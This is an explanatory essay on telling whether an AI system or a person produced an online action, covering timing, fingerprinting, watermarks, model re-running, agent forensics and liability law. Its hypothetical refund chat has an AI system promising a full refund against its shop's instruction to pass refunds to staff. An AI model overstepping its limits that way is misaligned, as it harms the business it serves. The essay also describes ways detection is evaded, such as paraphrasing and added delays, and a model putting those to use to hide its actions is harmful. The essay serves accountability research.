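Even if Li's thresholds were right, they would miss an occasional takeover. Suppose an AI system posts at hours 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, and its owner prompts one extra post at hour 8.5. The intervals are 4, 4, 0.5, 3.5 and 4 hours, with a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.36. The coefficient is

1.36 / 3.2 ≈ 0.43

and the account counts as autonomous. If the prompted post is the one that promises somebody money, the method has hidden the only action in dispute. A second prompted post at hour 9 would raise the coefficient to about 0.59, which is ambiguous. No score would show which posts the owner had prompted, because it describes the account as a whole.

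The refund chat has no heartbeat, since each reply answers a customer's message. The customer could look at response times instead. If replies 1 to 4 arrived within three seconds and replies 5 to 8 took a minute each, a person probably wrote the slower ones. But a shop can easily add a delay, as Gnewuch and colleagues did when they made software wait 50 seconds so it would pass for an employee.

### What a flag is worth

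Suppose someone builds a better test that judges single posts. It flags 80% of the posts that people directed and 30% of the rest, and people direct 20% of all posts. Out of 1,000 posts, 200 are directed and the test flags 160 of them. It also flags 240 of the 800 autonomous posts. The probability that a flagged post is directed is therefore

160 / (160 + 240) = 40%

So most flagged posts are autonomous, even though the test catches four out of five directed ones. An unflagged post is more informative, since only 40 of the 600 unflagged posts are directed. This lowers the probability that a post was directed from 20% to about 7%.

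If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, a flag from both would raise the probability that a person directed the post to 64%. Two tests that both rely on timing would not make independent mistakes. The result also depends heavily on the starting rate. If people directed half of all posts, a post with a single flag would have a 73% probability of being directed by a person. Nobody knows the starting rate or the error rates on Moltbook, so a researcher can't calculate any of these figures for a real post.

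### Fingerprints of web browsing

Websites can collect more evidence about their visitors than a reader can get from posts. A browser sends technical details in a characteristic arrangement, first to set up an encrypted connection and then in the headers of each request. Scripts on the page can also record mouse movements, key presses and scrolling, which together with the technical details form a fingerprint.

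Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tested whether fingerprints could identify six AI systems that operate web browsers, including those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each system visited seven test pages in 30 trials. The researchers also recorded 30 people on the same pages and 90 visits by traditional crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically). They then used a classifier to try to identify the visitor.

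| Evidence | Accuracy over a full visit |
|---|---|
| Mouse, keyboard and scrolling (crawlers left out) | 100% |
| Timing of requests | 85.7% |
| Request headers | 82.0% |
| Set-up of the encrypted connection | 76.7% |

The perfect score comes from a small, controlled test in which every visitor had the same tasks. Some differences were obvious, such as one system filling in forms without pressing any keys. The classifier was much weaker early in a visit, scoring a little over 60% after three requests on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. On the same measure, request timing scored only 54% for recognising people. Kang and colleagues also warn that accuracy may fall as the AI systems change.

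The human sample also has a weakness. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers had them use the researchers' laptop, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that machine. When the researchers removed the details most closely tied to a device or network, the score for recognising people from the connection set-up fell from 97% to 84%.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test, run between January and May 2026, that could also distinguish six such systems from people and from one another. The test used only technical details, not behaviour over a visit. Settings meant to disguise the software often made it easier to detect, presumably because they produced combinations of details that no ordinary browser sends.

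Takeovers are a harder problem, and Kang and colleagues did not test them, since each visit in their study had a single visitor throughout. Suppose an AI system fills a shopping basket and its user then takes over the same browser to pay. The browser and its connection stay the same, so the technical details still suggest that the software is acting. Only the mouse and keyboard record could reveal the change, and a user who takes over just to click "buy" adds very little to that record. The website may therefore attribute the purchase to the AI system even though a person made the final decision.

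### Bursts of posts

Very short gaps between posts are a cruder sign of software. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied 303 job offers on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI systems can hire people for tasks. Among offers posted through the site's interfaces for software, 41.8% of consecutive pairs were less than 60 seconds apart, compared with 16.7% among offers posted through the web page.

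Although the difference is large, a short gap is weak evidence about any single pair. Of the 75 pairs less than a minute apart, 41 (55%) came from the software interfaces and 34 from the web page. Long runs of offers by one account are better evidence. The busiest account on the software side posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds, a pace few people would keep up by hand.

Mehta and Deshkumar stress that the use of a software interface doesn't imply an autonomous AI system, since a person can use one directly or approve each post. The site's field for the type of poster contained "human" for 300 of the 303 offers, including every one that came through a software interface, so an outsider would have learned more from the timestamps than from that label.

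### Watermarks and text detectors

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's supplier builds into its text. In a widely used design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each choice. (Tokens in this sense are words or parts of words, unrelated to login tokens.) The model then favours green ones. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a checker who has the key counts the green tokens *g* among *n* and calculates

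*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

A high *z* means that the text contains more green tokens than chance would explain. If 150 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is about 7, which is practically impossible without the watermark. If 15 of 20 are green, the share is the same but *z* is only 2.2, and about 2% of unmarked texts would have at least that many green tokens. A reply in the refund chat may be only 20 tokens long. To run the test, the customer also needs the key or a checking service from the supplier. A missing watermark proves little because many models don't add one.

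Text detectors look for features typical of AI writing and don't need a key. Their published accuracy goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's detector of January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, and the company withdrew it six months later. Later detectors do much better on long, unedited text, but accuracy on student essays is a poor guide to accuracy on a 20-word apology for a damaged desk. Krishna and colleagues also showed in 2023 that paraphrasing cut one detector's success rate from 70% to 5% with false alarms held at 1%.

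Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that detecting AI text shows whether software produced the content, not whether a person directed it. Even a perfect detector would therefore leave the main question open. On Moltbook, it would identify the people who bypassed their AI systems and typed posts themselves, but it would classify a manifesto the same way whether a model wrote it on a person's instructions or spontaneously.

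### Running the model again

Someone with access to the model can check a text more directly by running the model again on the same input. Simply comparing the new output with the text often fails because rounding errors depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers, and that order changes with how busy the server is. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same model on the same input produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to choose the highest-scoring token every time. *LLM-42* (2026) found that such differences are rare for any single token, but one can change the rest of the text.

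Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, avoid this problem by checking one token at a time. The checker gives the model the original input and the disputed text together. At each position, the model scores every possible next token, given the text so far. Most systems add some randomness to these scores and pick the token with the highest total,

ℓ + *T*·*g*

where ℓ is the token's score, *T* is the setting for how much randomness to use, and *g* is a random number. The random numbers come from a starting value called the seed, so a checker with the same seed can reproduce them. The checker then measures how far the token in the text fell short of the winner.

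Suppose *T* is 1 and the disputed reply says "a full refund". If "full" has a score of 5.8 and a random number of 0.2, its total is 6.0. If "partial" has 6.1 and 0.4, its total is 6.5, and the model should have written "partial". A shortfall of 0.5 on one token might be a rounding difference, but many such shortfalls would suggest that the text came from somewhere else. When both sides ran the same model correctly, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, which means an average of less than one mismatch in a 40-token reply.

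Karvonen and colleagues designed the check to catch companies that run a cheaper or faulty version of a model, and it did so almost perfectly with 300 tokens of text. They did not test it on replies typed by a person. A stock phrase such as "I'm sorry to hear that" would probably match quite well whoever wrote it, so the check should work better on long or unusual replies.

The check also requires the exact input, the model and its settings, and the seed. The customer has none of these. An outsider can run the check alone only if the model is public and somebody discloses the rest. Otherwise the outsider needs the supplier's help, as with tracing an account through the supplier's logs. Exact repetition may become easier. *MarginGate* (2026) made one small model's output fully repeatable by rechecking about 19% of its steps, but only when the model always chose the highest-scoring token.

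Karvonen and colleagues criticise earlier methods that compared a model's internal calculations with a stored summary of them. A dishonest company could write any text, run it through the model and store a matching summary. The match would show that the model could process the text, but not that it had generated it. Checking against the seed is much stricter, but if the company can choose the input afterwards, it can tell the model to "repeat this sentence exactly", and almost any text will match. The check therefore proves little unless somebody outside the company fixed the input and the seed in advance, for example by holding a hash of them.

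### When a person dictates and the AI system rewrites

Suppose the employee in the refund chat tells the AI system "offer 30%, be polite" instead of typing reply 7 themselves, and the system writes and sends it. The employee decided the amount, but most signals visible from outside now point to the software.

| Signal | Employee types the reply | Employee dictates and the AI system rewrites |
|---|---|---|
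| Regular timing | May show a break in the rhythm | May show one, unless the message waits for its usual time |
| Browser fingerprint | Mouse and keyboard may reveal a person | Points to software |
| Burst posting | Usually absent | Points to software if present |
| Watermark | Absent | Present, if the model adds one |
| Text detector | Should point to a person | Should point to software |
| Re-running the model | Poor match, except for stock phrases | Good match, if the checker has the dictated instruction |

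The fingerprint, the watermark and the detector all correctly indicate that software produced the wording, but they don't show who made the offer. The watermark may also be absent, because the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content exempts systems that do standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. A shop could argue that polishing an employee's offer falls within that exemption.

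Timing is the only signal in the table that might depend on whether the employee was involved, but it is also the easiest to manipulate, since the employee can schedule the message or the software can add a delay. Re-running the model requires the instruction "offer 30%, be polite" in the input, and that instruction already shows where the offer came from. A customer who doesn't have it will have to ask the shop for its records.

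## Investigating a disputed action with access to the records

An investigator inside the shop can get records that the customer lacks, but some disappear within a day and others are easy to misread. The investigator should first preserve the evidence, then list the sources, align their clocks and build one timeline. They can safely trace the disputed action to its origin only after these steps, and should then label it and state how confident they are and which other explanations remain possible.

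The most detailed public guide to such records is *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), a study of OpenClaw, the software behind the Moltbook accounts. OpenClaw also works as a personal assistant that can run commands, edit files and send messages for its owner. Gruber and Hilgert describe their study as the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant.

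### Comparing the disk before and after each action

Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They then installed it on a simulated computer, copied the whole disk, performed one action, such as sending the assistant a request, and copied the disk again. A program compared the two copies and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed. After filtering out changes made by the operating system, they opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed.

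An investigator who arrives after an incident has no "before" copy, so this method is for learning the software in advance. Once investigators know that a reminder creates an entry in a particular file, they can look for that entry on another computer. The shop could prepare in the same way by taking over a test chat, sending a message, handing back control and noting which records change.

Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces into five groups, which also serve as a checklist.

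| Group | What it helps to establish | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | How the model reached a decision | Reasoning text or summaries |
| Identity and configuration | What the AI system was and what it could do | Settings, permissions, personality files |
| Knowledge | What it knew at the time | Daily notes, facts about the owner |
| Communication | Who told it what, and what they saw in return | Telegram and WhatsApp messages, attachments |
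| Actions | What it did | Tool calls and their results, scheduled jobs |

The richest source is the session transcript, a file in which each line records one event. It contains direct evidence of reasoning, communication and actions, and indirect evidence of the rest. It can also contain more than the owner saw, because with some models OpenClaw displays only the final answer, not the reasoning or tool calls. An owner may therefore be telling the truth when they say they never saw a command that appears in the transcript.

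The study covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and it excluded working memory and network traffic. The software was changing quickly, so the exact file locations may already be out of date, though the five groups should remain valid for longer.

### Preserving the evidence and listing the sources

When OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old. Someone who restarts it the next day to see what went wrong may therefore destroy the best evidence. Deleted transcripts are safer because OpenClaw only renames them and leaves them on the disk.

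*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes collecting evidence in the order in which it will vanish. Investigators would start with the model's calculations in the processor's memory, followed by the full text assembled for the model and any network traffic in transit. They would then collect logs, searchable document stores and saved tool calls, and finally the model's weights and training data. In practice, few investigators can capture the first items unless someone set up recording before the incident, and the weights and training data usually stay with the model's supplier.

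The shop's investigator should copy the switch's log, the employee's console log and the stored drafts, and ask the company that hosts the model to suspend deletion. Each copy needs a hash and a note of who handled it. The investigator should also record the model's version, because the supplier may update or retire the model before anyone can test it.

The list of sources should go beyond the AI system's own files. *FALC* (2026), a life-cycle model for AI forensics, includes traces on the user's device, on the server, in the communication between them and in the operating system. For each source, the investigator should note who controls it and what it would contain if complete. The investigator should also ask about any source that ought to exist but doesn't.

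Dehghantanha and Homayoun also tie confidence to the investigator's access. In their example, the model's owner can reach high-confidence findings, a company with only the deployment's logs reaches medium confidence, and an outsider who sees only inputs and outputs reaches low confidence. These levels suit the question of why a model behaved as it did, but they are too pessimistic about who sent a message, since a good switch log can establish that without access to the model's weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their workflow as a first scaffold, not yet evaluated on a set of real investigations.

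### Aligning clocks and building the timeline

The investigator should match records by shared identifiers where possible, and otherwise by time. OpenClaw gives each tool call an ID that appears in both the runtime log and the transcript, so the investigator can match the two entries even if their clocks differ. Telegram messages carry the sender's ID and the time in UTC. Where two sources share no identifier, the investigator can find the difference between their clocks by comparing the times they recorded for the same event, such as the sending of a particular message.

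The timeline should keep each original time beside the corrected one, name the source of every entry, and mark any gaps. If someone fills a gap by assuming that nothing changed, later readers will mistake the assumption for evidence.

### Tracing the action back

Suppose the disputed action is an assistant deleting a folder of photographs. The investigator works backwards through the transcript from the deletion to whatever prompted it, which may be a person's message, a stored note, a scheduled job or the model's own earlier reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert then place the action on a four-part scale.

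| Origin of the action | What the records might show |
|---|---|
| Directly instructed | The owner wrote "delete the holiday folder" |
| Interpreted from an ambiguous instruction | The owner wrote "free up some space" |
| Started by the AI system | Nobody asked for space or deletion, and the AI system decided to tidy up |
| Indeterminate | The transcript for that hour is missing |

If the owner scheduled "delete old photographs every Sunday" months earlier, the owner directly instructed the deletion, even if no message came just before it. Gruber and Hilgert treat the lack of a preceding message from the user as a sign of autonomy, which can be misleading for scheduled jobs.

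OpenClaw can start a helper, called a subagent, to do part of a task. The main AI system writes the helper's instructions, but the helper's transcript stores them as a message from the "user", so anyone who reads only that transcript will think the owner gave the order. The main transcript should contain the call that started the helper, with the task and the helper's session ID. An investigator has to find that call before attributing the order to a person.

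The other trap is a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert say this can suggest that someone has tampered with the transcript. A crash might also cause the mismatch, so it is a reason to investigate further but doesn't establish tampering. The check also depends on preserving the log early, because it may be gone after 24 hours.

An action can have more than one origin, depending on the question. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that cancels a flight reservation. It cancelled because of the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but it got the reservation number from the customer's first request. A method that names one "main" source would be wrong about either why the system cancelled or where it got the number.

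Liu and colleagues built a test of 1,396 such questions about policies, the source of particular values, the spread of failures and unsafe behaviour. On the held-out questions, their system identified the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large commercial model they tried. The system traces only the visible history, so it can find the message that contained a number but not the calculations that made the model use it. Asking separate questions is useful even without the software.

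### Limits on what the records can show

Repeating an action doesn't reliably reproduce its traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder under fixed conditions, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited its list of periodic tasks instead. An investigator who finds no scheduled job can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. Configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same across runs, so they are more consistent evidence than anything the model chose or wrote.

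OpenClaw doesn't store the exact text that the model received. An investigator can rebuild some of it from old settings files and from the transcript, which records what the AI system read and wrote. But if the owner changed a memory file in an ordinary text editor, the transcript won't show the change.

The model's visible reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenClaw saves only what the model's supplier sends, and for many leading models the supplier sends a summary and encrypts or withholds the full reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert also cite research in which models' output often omitted the cues that had shaped their answers. A line such as "the customer is upset, so I will offer more" belongs in the timeline, but it doesn't prove why the model made the offer.

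Sometimes the surviving records fit two possible origins equally well, and the correct finding is "insufficient evidence". In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested whether language models recognise this. They created pairs of failed runs in which the mistake began in different places but the visible records were identical. They told five models that "insufficient evidence" was an allowed answer, then tried a second instruction, to eliminate rival explanations before answering.

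| Model | Named one origin anyway | After the instruction to eliminate rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

These figures are for the more detailed records. When the records were very sparse, no model named an origin. Irrelevant detail seems to encourage unfounded answers, and human investigators may well make the same mistake. The second instruction also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline more often even when the records identified the origin (34.0% of cases, up from 24.3%).

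Zhu and Pu also found that logs can reliably show that a failure occurred while giving almost no help in explaining it. When the records contained only event types, statuses and similar data, the models detected almost every failure but located its origin at most 0.5% of the time. When Zhu and Pu removed only the content of the decisions from otherwise full records, accuracy in locating the origin fell to zero for every model.

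### Software that assigns blame

Developers have tried to automate this work for systems in which several AI programs cooperate on a task. Researchers call each program an "agent". A tool's "agent-level accuracy" is the share of failures for which it identifies the right program, and its "step-level accuracy" is the share for which it finds the decisive mistake.

A widely quoted agent-level figure, 53.5%, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025). They collected 184 failures from 127 systems, and three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The study defined the decisive mistake as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which applies the but-for test to each step.

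The 53.5% is an average of four results from GPT-4o when it read each whole log at once. This was a real improvement over random guessing, which scored 29% on the automatically generated systems and 12% on the hand-built one. People often quote the 53.5% beside a step-level accuracy of 14.2%, but that figure came from a different method that read the logs one step at a time. The whole-log method averaged 8.7% on steps, less than the 11.6% expected from guessing. It often identified the right program but the wrong mistake, a pattern that *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes.

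Newer tools are more accurate. *FALAT* (2026) reports 68.0% agent-level and 46.0% step-level accuracy on automatically generated systems, and 73.0% agent-level and 29.1% step-level accuracy on hand-built ones. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports overall accuracy of 72.3% at the agent level and 50.0% at the step level. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a tool that found the right step in 45.4% of failures on Zhang and colleagues' generated systems and 33.3% on the hand-built one.

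Jin and colleagues' tool also scored 84.1% and 91.4% on two other collections, after training on examples from each. Those collections seem easier, since GPT-5.6 Luna scored 54.4% and 63.6% on them without special training, but the tool's training on similar examples probably helped too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled mistake can distort scores. If mistakes usually occur early in a log, a tool can score well by guessing early steps.

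Better records also help. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a tool the full inputs and settings as well as the outputs, and its accuracy at identifying the step responsible for a failure rose from 17% to 30%. It rose another three percentage points when the tool could also rerun the system from a suspected step. By their analysis, developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures Zhang and colleagues studied from outputs alone.

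The two groups also define blame differently. Chen and colleagues blame a checker who should have caught a mistake and didn't, whereas Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive mistake. If an employee had approved reply 10 in the refund chat, the same log could put the employee at fault under the first definition and the AI system at fault under the second.

These tests concern teams of AI programs, not a person who takes over from an AI, and even the best tools are wrong too often to decide a dispute. The tools are more useful for producing a shortlist, as *StepFinder* (2026) recommends. On one collection, Jin and colleagues' tool ranked the right step first in 35.7% of failures and in its top five in 78.0%. Reading five steps instead of a hundred saves a lot of time, but the right step may not be among them.

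### A finding on the refund chat

Suppose the customer claims the full refund the day after the chat. A manager refuses, believing the employee promised it without permission. The shop's log is simpler than the one recommended earlier. It records messages and changes of control but doesn't label each message with who was in control. Every reply goes out through one account.

| Entry | Time (UTC) | Account | Event |
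|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 14:01:48.6 | employee-4417 | Takeover |
| 39 | 14:02:15.0 | shop-chat | Reply 5 |
| 46 | 14:04:30.2 | shop-chat | Reply 7, offering 30% |
| 49 | 14:05:40.0 | shop-chat | Reply 8 |
| 50 | 14:06:31.7 | customer | Says that 30% is not enough |
| 52 | 14:06:58.0 | shop-chat | Reply 9 |
| 57 | 14:08:02.4 | customer | Asks for all the money back |
| 58 | 14:08:21.0 | shop-chat | Reply 10, promising a full refund |

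The table omits some routine entries, but entry 51 is missing from the log itself, so an investigator can't determine from this log alone who produced or approved reply 10. The remaining entries support the manager, because they show the employee taking over and never handing back. But the missing entry covers something that happened between 14:06:31.7 and 14:06:58.0, and if that was a hand-back, the AI system sent the reply.

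The model host's records show that the model produced the exact text of reply 10 at 14:08:20.1, and that its input contained no instruction from the employee to offer a refund. The employee therefore neither typed nor dictated the promise. But the shop's software requests drafts from the model even while an employee is in control, so the employee could have read this draft and pressed send. The AI system was the producer, but the approver is still indeterminate.

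The employee's console recorded a click on "hand back" at 15:08:33.5. The console uses British Summer Time, an hour ahead of UTC, which seems to put the hand-back at 14:08:33.5 UTC, about 12 seconds after the promise. If so, the employee was still in control then and must have sent the draft.

But the console's clock is also wrong. It shows reply 5 leaving at 15:03:56.1 and reply 8 at 15:07:21.2. With the hour subtracted, these times are 101.1 and 101.2 seconds later than the switch's times for the same messages. The corrected time of the hand-back is 14:06:52.3, which is inside the gap and 88.7 seconds before the promise. A backup of the switch's log contains entry 51, which records a hand-back at that moment. The entry's hash matches the one stored in entry 52.

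| Evidence considered | Producer of reply 10 | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| Switch's log, with the gap overlooked | Employee (unjustified) | None (unjustified) |
| Switch's log, with the gap noticed | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Model host's records added | AI system | Indeterminate |
| Entry 51 restored | AI system | None |

The restored entry clears the employee of approving the promise. Because the entry is in the backup but not in the live log, a fault may have deleted it or someone may have removed it. The investigator should find out who could edit the log after the backup.

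On Gruber and Hilgert's scale, the AI system started this action. The customer initiated the reply by asking for the money, but a customer can't instruct the AI system on the shop's behalf, and the shop had instructed it to pass refund requests to staff. The amount came from the customer's message in entry 57. The model may have treated the untagged reply 7 as permission to make its own offers.

The host can test that last explanation because it kept the exact input and still runs the same version of the model. One rerun would prove little, so suppose it runs the input 50 times as it was and 50 times with the employee's messages tagged "written by staff". The model promises a full refund in 31 of the first 50 runs and in 4 of the second. The missing tags would then account for about 27 of every 31 promises, which makes them the probable cause of this one. The investigator could report:

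> The AI system wrote reply 10, and the switch sent it without an employee's approval (high confidence). Nobody at the shop instructed the AI system to offer a full refund (high confidence). The AI system probably made the offer because the chat software had stored the employee's 30% offer as the model's own (moderate confidence). The model might have offered the full refund even with correct labels, as it did in 4 of 50 tests. We have not established why entry 51 was missing from the live log.

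## Deciding who is responsible

The investigator cleared the employee of promising the full refund, but the customer may not care who promised it. The shop put a person and a piece of software behind one name, so it should usually pay the refund, whichever of them made the promise. Attribution still matters for deciding what the shop, its employee and its suppliers owe one another, and whether anyone deserves punishment.

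### The airline that blamed its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduced fare, and the airline refused.

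In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

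Although Air Canada supplied no information about how its chatbot worked, both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, so nobody had to investigate who wrote the answer. The result would very probably have been the same if an employee had written it, because employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work.

The ruling has limited weight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to a legal mailing list, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. It also rests on negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the customer relied on a careless statement and lost money as a result. Moffatt bought flights because of the chatbot's answer, whereas the customer in the refund chat had already bought the desk. Whoever typed reply 10, that customer would do better to argue that the promise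 settled the complaint and became a contract, or that consumer law gives them a refund for damaged goods even without the promise.

### Contracts made by software

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) is a template for national laws from the UN's trade-law commission, and it binds nobody until a country enacts it. It allows two parties to agree on a procedure for attributing what their automated systems do. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under the accompanying guide, courts should look for whoever has the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The shop meets all three criteria in the refund chat, so reply 10 is attributed to it even though nobody there knew about the reply or expected it.

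UNCITRAL uses "attribution" in a narrower sense than an investigator would. Its rule connects a system's output to a person or company, never to the system itself. The rule helps identify who is accountable, but it does not determine who or what produced an action, and it leaves liability to other laws.

Under an optional article, the customer can't rely on an action if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. A full refund for a broken desk is an ordinary offer, so the customer could rely on it. They could not have relied on a promise by the software to pay ten times the price. The shop's private instruction to pass refund requests to staff wouldn't help the shop, because the customer never saw it. A visible label on reply 10, with a clear notice that only staff can grant refunds, might have helped, subject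 to consumer law.

US law reaches a similar result with less detail. The U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (2010) protects a contract made by an "electronic agent" (here, an automated program) if the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound, but it doesn't explain when that is so. State law fills much of the gap through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under that act, a program is its user's tool, and two programs can make a contract that no person has read. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program can sometimes undo it if the program gave them no chance to correct it. The company has no matching right to undo its own program's mistakes and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

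Companies that trade with each other can settle more of this in advance. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a joint project with UNCITRAL, provides terms for doing so. Such terms could require each side to record takeovers and specify which log prevails when two conflict.

### Claims that depend on the producer

Responsibility is harder to decide for injuries than for refunds. Suppose the Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin had hit a pupil. A negligence claim over the remote worker's "No" would depend on what the worker could see and what a careful worker would have answered. A product-liability claim would depend on whether the software was unreasonably unsafe, for instance because it relied on a one-word answer. The two claims may have different defendants. An employer is normally liable for an employee's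 carelessness but often not for an independent contractor's, so the worker's contract could matter too.

The shop also has reason to try to recover its loss from its suppliers. If the desk cost £400, the AI system's promise of a full refund exceeded the employee's £120 offer by £280. The investigator's tests suggested that the missing author tags caused most such promises, which gives the shop an argument against the supplier of its chat software. Its argument against the model's supplier is weaker, because the model rarely promised a full refund once the messages were correctly labelled. The shop's contract with either supplier may exclude the claim. A lawsuit over £280 isn't worthwhile, but the same fault in 5,000 chats would cost £1.4 million.

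Disciplining the employee requires more precise attribution than either claim does. Even if the shop has to honour both promises, the employee should be held responsible only for the 30% offer.

Safety statistics can be badly misleading if they don't separate the person's actions from the AI system's. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 20 crashes in 10 million miles, and four of them happened in the 10,000 miles that remote staff drove. The combined rate is two crashes per million miles, but the rate is about 1.6 for the software and 400 for the remote drivers. The combined figure makes the software look slightly worse than it is and hides a serious problem with remote driving.

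Criminal law depends most on individual conduct, but it can punish someone who did not produce the action. In March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled emergency braking when the software was in control and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene without any alert from the system. Vasquez had been streaming a television show on a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The conviction rested on a duty to watch the road, and a log of who controlled the steering would not have shown that duty.

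### Responsibility that follows control

Under British law, responsibility will depend on both control and duty. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines the "user-in-charge" as a person in an approved car who is able to take control but is not doing so while its self-driving feature is on. That person commits no offence through the way the car drives. The car can end this immunity by issuing a demand to take over. Suppose it issues the demand at 10:00:00 and allows ten seconds. The user is immune if the car jumps a red light at 10:00:08, but if it does so at 10:00:12 they can be guilty even if they never touched the wheel, unless the offence results from certain failures of the vehicle.

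The Act also covers mistakes by the car that still have effects after the user takes control. If the car steers into a bus lane and the user then takes over, the user is still immune for an offence that results from what the car did. They lose that immunity if their own driving afterwards falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributes to the offence. This rule is sensible because someone who takes over a car in a bad position needs a moment to correct it.

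The immunity's main weakness is that users who claim it in a criminal case must prove that they were in charge in this limited sense and that the deadline had not passed. The best evidence is in the car's recorder, so an innocent user could be convicted if the recorder failed.

While the feature is on, the company that answers for the vehicle's authorisation is responsible for the driving, as JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains. Insurers already have primary civil liability under a 2018 act, so an injured person need not wait for the companies to settle who is responsible. The immunity is not yet in use. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. The rules on permits for passenger services took effect on 15 May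 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

A remote operator cannot be a user-in-charge, because a user-in-charge must be in the vehicle. Germany's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), an ordinance on remotely driven vehicles, makes the remote person the legal driver while they are steering or obliged to steer. It therefore covers someone who should have been steering but wasn't. To apply it, an investigator needs to know what the person was supposed to be doing as well as what the control-state log shows.

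CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* describes a possible future use in which a self-driving delivery van gets stuck at roadworks. A remote driver takes over for a few seconds, steers around the obstacle and hands back control. During those seconds, the remote driver has a driver's duties and liability. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable for accidents throughout, even when it is not at fault. The maker of the remote-driving equipment may be liable under product law.

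The keeper must also employ the remote driver directly. According to Bird & Bird's *Germany*, this rules out businesses that would supply remote chauffeurs to private car owners. But it also prevents disputes over whether the remote driver was an employee or someone else's contractor. The ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial, and Bird & Bird expects further debate over who pays when the technology fails. If the connection drops during a turn, the remote driver may still be obliged to steer but be unable to.

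### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has banned the argument that Rivers found remarkable. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, presented the law as a guardrail that would hold up as the technology changes.

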